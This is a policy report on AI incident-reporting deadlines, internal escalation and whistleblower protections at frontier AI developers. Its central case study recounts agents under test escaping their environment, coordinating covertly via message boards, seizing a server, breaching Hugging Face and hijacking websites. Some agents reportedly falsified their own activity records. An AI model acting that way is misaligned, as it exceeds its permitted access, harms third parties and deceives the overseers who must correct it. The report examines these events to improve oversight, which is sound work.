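| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | A state office | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Nobody named | Report to the state |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nobody named | Report to the state |
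| NIST framework | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | None | Suggests giving someone responsibility for deactivating a system | Suggests documenting how staff handle incidents |

The EU Code and the state laws concentrate on when a company must tell the authorities, and let the company decide how engineers' warnings reach executives. However, SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, so a definite commitment in a framework to pause any agent that escapes its test environment would be enforceable.

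Staff also need to practise the procedure. NVIDIA's framework includes safety drills, which helped it get the top score on risk culture. These drills could also test escalation. For example, the company could page the on-call lead at 3 a.m. on a Sunday about a simulated incident and time how long it takes for someone to pause the work.

### The deadlines for telling the authorities

The EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The EU Code sets a reporting deadline in days for each type of harm. Developers that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, have only the Act's wording as guidance.

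Suppose an engineer notices at 6 p.m. on Friday 8 January 2027, a week after RAISE takes effect, that one of the company's AI agents may have broken into another company's systems. If every deadline runs from that moment, the reports are due as follows.

| Limit | When it applies | Hours | Due at 6 p.m. on |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, 24 hours | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 | Saturday 9 January |
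| EU Code, 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 48 | Sunday 10 January |
| New York, 72 hours | Any other critical safety incident | 72 | Monday 11 January |
| EU Code, 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach | 120 | Wednesday 13 January |
| EU Code, 10 days | A person's death | 240 | Monday 18 January |
| EU Code, 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 360 | Saturday 23 January |
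| California, 15 days | Any other critical safety incident | 360 | Saturday 23 January |

The table counts exact hours. A regulator that counted whole calendar days would allow slightly longer.

A break-in at another company most obviously falls under the EU's five-day limit. But on Friday evening the engineer can't know whether the systems belong to a hospital or a power company, so the safest course is to work to the shorter limits until someone has confirmed that they don't apply.

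#### Whose knowledge starts the clock

Under the EU Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, reporting deadlines run from when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger them. In California, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the critical safety incident, as Kodama and Chen explain.

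New York's 72-hour deadline runs from the developer's "determination" that an incident has occurred, or from its learning facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one has, as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If only a determination started the 72 hours, a company could delay the deadline by postponing the meeting at which it would decide. The word "or" leaves some room to argue about which applies, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) treats reasonable belief as the standard.

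All these provisions refer to what the company knows, but individual employees notice the problems. The EU Code's glossary doesn't define awareness. Courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so a developer would be unwise to assume that the reporting deadline starts running only when its general counsel finds out. That assumption would also give managers a reason to keep bad news from the lawyers.

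#### What the report must contain

Companies can report an incident before they fully understand it. Under the EU Code, the initial report covers what the company knows about the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and its own response. An analysis of the root cause can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In New York, a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to.

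The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*), so a company can prepare much of the paperwork in advance. The Code also says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives lawyers one less reason to delay it.

### From Friday evening to Monday

No rule divides the 72 hours between the people involved. One workable division would be:

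1. *By 6:30 p.m. on Friday,* the engineer phones the on-call incident lead, without asking a manager first.
2. *By 7 p.m.,* the lead either establishes that it is a false alarm or pauses the agent, and staff preserve the logs.
3. *By 10 p.m.,* security staff identify the other company, warn it and ask whether anyone could be hurt. If so, 20 hours remain before the 24-hour limit.
4. *By 6 p.m. on Saturday,* lawyers and risk staff judge which legal definitions the incident might meet.
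5. *By 6 p.m. on Sunday,* they have a draft report, with the gaps marked. If critical infrastructure is involved, they have to file it with the AI Office by then.
6. *By noon on Monday,* an executive approves the New York report, with six hours to spare.

If the engineer emails a manager who reads the message at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed. That leaves nine hours before New York's 72-hour deadline and 57 before the EU's 120-hour deadline. A company can miss a deadline even when everyone is fairly prompt. If a manager, a director, a lawyer and an executive each take a day in turn, the report is ready after 96 hours, a day late for New York and a day early for the EU.

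A short deadline requires weekend cover, a deputy who can sign when the executive is unavailable, and a way for engineers to escalate without going through their manager. A 15-day limit puts much less pressure on a company to make these arrangements. However, a faster report is less detailed, and staff may spend time on it that they need for containing the damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest a simple notice in such cases, followed by a full account once the incident is over.

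### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's accounts show that staff had received warnings several times before the break-in.

The earliest warning came in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that let agents communicate when they were supposed to work separately. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

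On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' activity knocked out a shared internal server late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders opened a security incident, took the server offline, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board that responders had found eight days earlier, or understand why communication between the agents mattered.

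The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

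On 19 July, another alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff first saw the warning signs.

OpenAI told outsiders quickly once it understood what had happened. The delay came earlier, when staff saw the signs but did not pass on their full significance. No reporting deadline would have shortened this part of the delay, because the period for reporting the break-in could not begin until the break-in had happened. If the EU's five-day limit applied, OpenAI would have had until about 25 July to report what it discovered on 20 July.

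#### OpenAI's explanation and its new rules

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, makes a weaker admission by using "could have" instead.

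OpenAI says the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, so recognising it required several specialist teams. This is plausible, because the responders in July dealt competently with a compromised server, and a security team might reasonably regard that as the whole job. But OpenAI's explanation doesn't fully account for the decision on 27 June, when responders already knew that agents were using a message board and moving around the network. Those responders needed a rule under which stopping was the default.

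OpenAI has since moved towards such a rule. Its monitors now read models' written reasoning and alert security and research staff, which OpenAI aims to do within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. In August, OpenAI was also working on severity levels to determine what staff must escalate, a clearer list of the teams that must respond, and rules on who can stop a test or approve its restart.

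These plans cover what triggers an escalation, who receives it, the time limit and who has the authority to stop. They are less clear about recording a decision *not* to stop, the decision that mattered on 27 June. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have helped only if the team had then stopped the test, so the new expectation to pause probably matters more than the faster alert. False alarms will also interrupt some experiments, and managers will have to resist loosening the rule when this happens repeatedly.

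#### What outsiders could verify

OpenAI invited researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received more than a thousand transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

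The researchers did not investigate how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI limited the period they covered to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the account of who knew what, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organisational failures.

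State investigators may be able to fill this gap. California's attorney general has announced an investigation and Alabama's has issued a subpoena, according to TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Investigators with legal powers can ask for the June alert and the messages about it instead of relying on the company's summary.

### Later disclosures

*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, 4 September) reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept the incident quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Outside researchers had found the agents' posts and published their findings.

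OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. It explained that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Similarity is a poor reason to leave out an incident, because repeated escapes suggest a wider problem than a single badly isolated test, though it might justify describing several incidents in one report. A researcher at the non-profit CivAI soon counted 18 more sites that the agents had used between May and July, according to Euronext's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites*.

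On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what people intended. With it, OpenAI released six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

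More cases emerged later that month, involving an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece written after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, lists these cases and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Its three authors campaign for whistleblowers and chose their examples to support their argument. Still, outsiders made both the Hugging Face and wiki incidents public before OpenAI acknowledged its part.

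### Did the law require a report?

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The obstacle is the definition of a *critical safety incident*, which Arnold and Llerena find is identical in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

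The agents clearly got around controls. It was harder to judge whether they had "deceived" OpenAI in July, when Arnold and Llerena were writing. METR later found that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, which strengthens the case that they did, but someone would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need to investigate to settle these questions, although a report is meant to prompt that investigation.

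European law is less clear. TNW argues that the Act's duties begin only when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the internal model that did most of the damage. But the EU Code's commitment on serious incidents applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which its recitals define to include development before release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also ran code on a Hugging Face server, and OpenAI sells a version of that model with more safeguards.

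OpenAI filed a report with the Commission about the German wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. It is also unclear which of the Code's deadlines would apply, since nobody has shown that the takeover caused measurable harm.

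Even a mandatory report might not have informed the public, because SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public records law, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the text. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to disclose details, but other developers may not hear about a weakness they also have.

### Near misses

The EU Code defines a *near miss* as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". The incident OpenAI's team saw in late May was probably a near miss. Agents had got out of their test environment but, as far as anyone knew at the time, had done no serious harm.

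Companies include near misses in the EU's incident reports only after a serious incident. They must then report any connected patterns from their *post-market monitoring*, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". The initial report doesn't include this information, so the AI Office may not receive it until the final report, up to 60 days after the company has resolved the incident. Post-market monitoring begins when a model goes on sale, so it would not cover a near miss during the testing of an unreleased model, like the one in May.

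A company could base a good near-miss log on NIST's GOVERN 4.3, but the wording doesn't mention near misses or specify who should receive information about incidents, or when.

None of these instruments sets a deadline specifically for reporting near misses. The state laws' category for deceptive models comes closest because it doesn't require injury. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress from Rep. Trahan's office, went further by listing loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even without harm, though Trahan has since revised the bill.

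Soon after the break-in, METR urged companies to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. With such a log, OpenAI's responders could have searched for "message board" on 5 July and found the entries from May and June.

The case against compulsory reporting is that it could overwhelm a small state office with minor events and discourage companies from looking for them. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer. The case is good against a 72-hour deadline for every near miss, but weaker against periodic totals. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that those that look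 hardest for problems don't suffer for it. Large developers in California already have to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. That summary could include a count of near misses and a paragraph on the worst.

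## Raising concerns inside the company

Monitoring tools caught some of the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, but many problems trigger no alert. An employee who notices one usually tells a manager first. If the manager disagrees or does nothing, the employee needs another route, and what that route has to offer depends on the kind of concern:

- *A breach.* The company promised to run a test before release and skipped it. Someone has to establish the facts, much as in a case of fraud.
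- *A danger that breaks no rule.* A model passes every required test, but an engineer suspects that it has learned to recognise tests. Someone with technical knowledge has to judge whether she is right, and needs the authority to act if she is.
- *A disagreement.* Everyone has seen the same results, and the engineer thinks the risk is too high while the executive does not. There is nothing to investigate. She needs a way to put her objection in front of the people deciding, and to get an answer before the release.

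Most reporting channels work best for breaches of rules, because companies built them to handle problems such as fraud and harassment. An engineer who uses one to raise a disagreement may be told, correctly, that nobody has broken a rule.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the workplace safety standard

Control A.3.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 calls for a process through which people can report concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system at any stage of the system's life. "Concerns" is broad enough that the process could cover dangers and disagreements as well as breaches. A company that wants a certificate has to compare its own controls with the standard's list and justify any it leaves out, so it can't omit A.3.3 without giving a reason.

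According to a separate annex of guidance, the process should offer confidentiality, anonymity or both, and the company should promote it to employees and contractors. Qualified people with the power to investigate should run it. They should escalate reports to management promptly and respond within a suitable time, and the company should protect both reporters and investigators from reprisals.

ISO/IEC (2023) labels this annex "normative", which normally means it is part of the requirements. But the guidance uses "should", which marks a recommendation in ISO standards, and a company doesn't have to justify departing from it. A developer could probably satisfy A.3.3 with a web form that collects the employee's name and goes to a product manager.

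Companies that sell compliance software tend to blur the distinction between requirements and good practice. For example, ISMS.online's *Is Reporting AI Concerns Optional* calls access through several channels "mandatory" and presents quarterly reviews of the system as a requirement of the standard. Both practices are sensible, but A.3.3 requires neither.

ISO 45001, the international standard for health and safety at work, has a firmer rule on reprisals than ISO/IEC 42001. One of its main clauses requires top management to protect workers from reprisals when they report incidents, hazards, risks or opportunities. The clause uses "shall", and a certified company can't opt out of it. It also covers hazards in general, so workers don't have to show that anyone broke a rule. A developer certified to both standards would therefore have a firmer duty to protect a technician who reports a loose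 cable in a data centre than a researcher who reports a dangerous model. ISO/IEC 42001 could have included the same requirement, since it has the same structure and also has a clause on leadership.

### California's anonymous process

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists a matching duty in Illinois's SB 315.

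The second ground matters because it covers dangers that break no rule. But the act sets a high threshold, defining catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who thought a chatbot was making some users' mental illness worse would probably have no right to use the process, however good her evidence was.

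The right also belongs only to "covered employees", those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors do not qualify, and a product engineer who happens to find a problem may not either. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly.

After an employee files a report, the company must update them every month on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any who are accused of wrongdoing in the report. These provisions are among the strongest on internal reporting in any AI instrument, because they stop a manager from quietly closing a case and bring the concern to the board without the employee having to approach a director.

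SB 53's deadlines for updates on internal reports are slow compared with a release schedule. If an engineer reports on 4 January that a model due out on 25 January is dangerous, the company doesn't have to update her until early February, and the directors may not see her report until the end of March, about nine weeks after the launch. A company could easily send reports about a pending release to the board at once, but SB 53 doesn't require it.

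### What the companies promise

In the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues scored company frameworks on "speak-up culture", and the scores varied more than on most criteria. Anthropic and G42 received 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Almost all the others received 10% or less.

Anthropic's score reflected three promises. Staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of "potential instances of noncompliance", a policy would protect them from retaliation, and the company would not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. G42 promised clear channels for anonymously reporting "potential concerns of non-compliance", and a prompt response. Microsoft extended its existing reporting channels to cover concerns about its framework, with anonymity and protection from retaliation. xAI promised to protect people who report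 noncompliance, including those who report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

Nearly all of this concerns breaches. An Anthropic or G42 employee who thought the framework itself had missed a danger would have had to argue that the omission breached it.

The Future of Life Institute's index, which used evidence up to June 2026, gives a different ranking. The institute scored companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI averaged 1.0, partly because the institute gives no points where it has no information and xAI did not answer the 2026 survey. SaferAI would give a good mark for a sentence in a framework, whereas the institute asked who receives a report and how soon they reply.

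OpenAI moved in the other direction because its promise not to retaliate is in a separate staff policy, not in the framework that SaferAI scored. The location also matters legally, because California can penalise a developer for breaking its published framework. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people in AI companies who want to raise concerns, warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that an internal policy gives employees no enforceable rights unless it explicitly creates them.

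The index's individual scores may be unreliable. OpenAI scores 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes this. It also scores 10 for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but AIWI could not find such a channel in the policy.

#### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025 and has revised it since. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes a system in which anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer go to the company's president. In the framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic had promised a way to escalate such reports to board members. The president and the officer at the time were both Anthropic co-founders, so an employee might reasonably have preferred to report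 to the board. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute still scored Anthropic 0 on having a separate channel for reports about senior executives.

The policy covers a wider range of concerns than its title suggests. The institute gave it full marks for protecting reports of inadequate risk management, including pressure to deploy a model despite worrying levels of risk. An employee could therefore use the policy to report some dangers even when no specific rule has been broken.

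#### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI distinguishes rule violations from dangers more clearly than any other developer with a public policy. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), the AI safety example covered only violations of laws, regulation or company policies. The revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, has an "AI Safety Concerns" category for any good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm. Its examples include new risks from a model's capabilities and gaps in the launch process.

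OpenAI treats the two categories differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.

When someone raises a safety concern, the Compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the matter is a business decision that the appropriate people are already handling. Under the policy, this process is not a formal investigation and has no deadline. The new time limits that AIWI praises appear only in the policy's section on misconduct.

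This division makes some sense, since a formal investigation would be an odd way to decide whether a safeguard is strong enough. But an engineer who reports a colleague for misusing company money can expect an update within a month, while one who reports a dangerous model is promised only a notice that the review has finished. SB 53 would entitle her to monthly updates if her concern met the act's high threshold. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy doesn't mention those updates, the quarterly reports to directors or the annual notice of employees' rights. OpenAI may provide all three in practice, but staff can't learn that from the policy.

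OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was well intended, well reasoned and properly debated. If it was, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is true, and a company could hardly function otherwise. But employees have to judge for themselves whether the debate was good enough, and the colleagues whose view prevailed will usually think it was.

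| | A breach | A danger that breaks no rule | A disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.3.3 | Covered | Covered | Arguably covered, but with no procedure |
| California SB 53 | Violations of the act | Only a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Not covered |
| Anthropic's noncompliance policy | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Partly, as inadequate risk management | Not covered; staff can comment on Risk Reports |
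| OpenAI's policy | Formal investigation, with time limits | Review by Compliance and experts, with no time limit | Encourages debate, but gives no right to a written answer |

### Who has published a policy, and do staff trust it?

OpenAI is the only major frontier developer to have published a general whistleblowing policy in full. Anthropic has published the whistleblowing policy that covers its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not its policies on other misconduct. The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, although several of these companies mention reporting in a code of conduct or elsewhere. Meta has published a harassment policy but not its whistleblower policy. It told the institute that it was developing a protocol for reporting serious AI dangers and breaches of its framework.

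AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for publication, argues that these policies contain no trade secrets and that companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML already publish theirs. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company he declined to name had sent a cease-and-desist letter in response to the campaign.

A published policy on raising concerns doesn't show whether anyone uses the reporting channel. The Future of Life Institute says companies that are open about their reporting systems, including Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, publish annual statistics on reports. None of the nine AI developers it rated scored above 0 for measuring whether its reporting system works.

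Some evidence suggests that staff neither know nor trust these channels, but there is no good estimate of how many. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that a large share did not know of their company's system or did not understand it, but it gives no percentage. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". People who answer a whistleblowing charity's questions are probably more worried than the average employee, so these accounts can't show how common the problem is. AIWI has since launched a larger survey, developed with Coventry University, for staff at six developers, and plans to publish a report. Companies could collect better figures themselves. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree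 that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

Distrust of internal channels may be rational. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. This is weaker evidence against internal channels than it seems, because most people try those first anyway, including about 75% of those who later received an award from the programme. The two figures describe different populations, so they don't show that internal reporters face roughly six times the risk of retaliation, as a direct comparison would imply. Award winners are a small group whose tips succeeded, and someone who goes straight to a regulator can often stay unknown to the employer. The figures do suggest that employers can only punish people for reports they know about, which is a good reason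 to offer anonymity.

Companies also stand to gain from internal reporting. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The study shows only an association, but it is consistent with the hospital research in which better teams reported more of their errors.

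### Recording dissent before a release

No frontier developer appears to have published a procedure for formal dissent, such as attaching a written minority opinion to a release decision. The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies on whether they give a right to appeal the outcome of an investigation to an independent body or a board committee. Google scored 5 out of 10, and the other eight scored 0. At OpenAI, Compliance can take a safety concern to the board's committee, but the employee who raised it can't require Compliance to do so.

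Anthropic comes closest, because staff comments accompany its Risk Reports to the board. But a comment might not relate to a particular launch, and nobody has to answer it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a working model. Its procedures cover the regulator's own staff, not workers at the plants it licenses, and a reorganisation that began in 2025 may change the details. The procedure for objecting before a decision is called *non-concurrence*:

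1. An employee who disagrees with a draft decision declines to endorse it and explains why in writing.
2. The managers responsible for the draft reply in writing, and may change it.
3. The objection and the reply go with the draft to the official who signs it.

The official can still go ahead, but only with the objection on file. After a decision, an employee can submit a *differing professional opinion*. A small panel, usually including someone from a list the employee proposed, reviews it. A senior manager then gives a written decision, which the employee can appeal to the top of the agency.

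Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this second procedure in July 2013. He argued that the reactors should shut down until their operator had shown that they met their licence's earthquake requirements. The panel disagreed, and Peck lost his appeal in September 2014. He got a detailed technical answer from people who had not made the original decision, but the process took 14 months, and the plant kept running throughout.

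An AI developer that releases several models a year could not wait that long, so non-concurrence would suit it better. If a tester thought a model due out in three weeks was too dangerous, she could have two days to write a one-page objection, and the executive in charge could have two more to write a one-page reply. The chief executive and the board's safety committee would receive both before the launch. If the tester was wrong, the company would have lost a few hours of an executive's time.

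Companies have reasons to hesitate. Transformer reports that executives fear making their companies unmanageable, and a procedure open to thousands of employees could produce an objection to every launch. Limiting it to people who worked on the assessment would mostly solve that problem. Lawyers may have a stronger objection, since a written warning from the company's own tester would be very useful to anyone suing if the model later caused the harm it predicted. But a company that avoids such records also deprives its directors of them, and a sensible written reply to the warning might help the company's defence.

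### A dismissal with two explanations

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, as the *Wall Street Journal* first reported. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT that Sam Altman had announced the previous October. According to TechSpot, a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, and OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to any issues she had raised. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* quotes her calling the allegation "absolutely false". Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's “Adult Mode”* reports that she was fired after a leave of absence.

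The public facts fit both accounts, so an outsider probably could not choose between them. Only the company has the complaint, the interview notes and the messages between the people who made the decision. It also owes the colleague privacy, so it could not easily publish this evidence even if it fully supported the company's account.

The timing of a policy executive's dismissal proves little, because objecting to products is part of the job and almost any dismissal will come soon after an objection. A company can also have mixed motives. It might receive a genuine complaint about an executive and punish her more harshly because her objections had been a nuisance. To show this, she would need to know how the company treated executives who faced similar complaints but had never opposed a launch, and there may be none.

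Her objection was also the kind that reporting rules protect least. It was mainly a disagreement about a product, and sexual content in a chatbot is well outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's revised policy might have covered it as a possible harm to users, but that version is dated 12 January, and she may have left by then.

Most retaliation is probably less visible than a dismissal. OpenAI's policy bans demotion, isolation and other negative treatment, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. The company needs some exclusion like this so that it can still give bad reviews to people who have raised concerns. But a bad review is an easy way to punish someone without admitting it, and the EU Code's indicator on retaliation explicitly includes negative evaluations.

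A dated record of dissent would help whichever side was telling the truth, because a reviewer could compare the employee's evaluations before and after the objection. The company could also ask a director or an outside investigator to approve the dismissal of anyone who had formally objected to a release in the past year. This would not protect anyone who had really mistreated a colleague, because the director or investigator would also see the evidence of mistreatment.

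Companies would catch some of the less obvious retaliation if they checked on employees who report problems for longer. After certain misconduct investigations, OpenAI may contact the person who made the report 30 to 45 days later to ask about retaliation. Its policy doesn't provide for the same check after a review of a safety concern. None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index scored any points for monitoring retaliation for at least 12 months. If an engineer reports a problem in March and the company closes the case in April, even a 45-day check would be over by mid-June, months before her manager decides her bonus in December.

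## Taking concerns outside the company

If a company does not act on an employee's internal report, she can take it to a regulator, a member of Congress, a journalist or an outside expert. Whether the company can then legally fire her depends on what she disclosed and to whom.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits AI badly

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worry AI staff involve nothing illegal. For example, an engineer might find that a model behaves safely only when it recognises a test. No US statute specifically forbids a company from training or selling such a model. If she warned a government agency and the company dismissed her for it, in many states she would have no clear protection, because she had reported a danger rather than an offence.

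*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when a government employee makes them. Laws protecting private-sector employees mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for instance, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. An AI engineer could use it if executives had misled investors about a model's safety, but she would have to present a warning about people's lives as a complaint that shareholders were misled.

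### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

In 2024 the main obstacle to taking concerns outside the company was a contract in which OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their *vested equity*, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and *OpenAI exodus*, a commentary on that spring's departures, puts it at 85% of his family's net worth. After press coverage in May, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity, and it released most former staff from the promise.

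A *non-disparagement* agreement like this one stops people from criticising the company even when they use only public facts, so the usual argument about protecting secrets doesn't justify it. Kokotajlo remained under a non-disclosure agreement, which protects confidential information.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. All the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that covered criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to stop punishing people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They also asked for a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators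 and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

OpenAI agreed in its reply that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both are inside the company, so OpenAI did not address the request for an independent organisation. No US law has implemented that request since.

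### California

Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected AI staff who take concerns outside the company, but only if they are "covered employees", the same risk specialists who can use the act's anonymous internal process. They can report to the state attorney general or a federal authority. They can also tell a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. As with the internal process, they need reasonable cause to believe that there is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer can't use a contract to prevent such a report.

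If the company fires a covered employee and she sues, she first has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for a legitimate reason. Shifting the burden of proof helps her because the company holds most of the documents. A court can grant temporary relief before the trial and award her legal fees if she wins.

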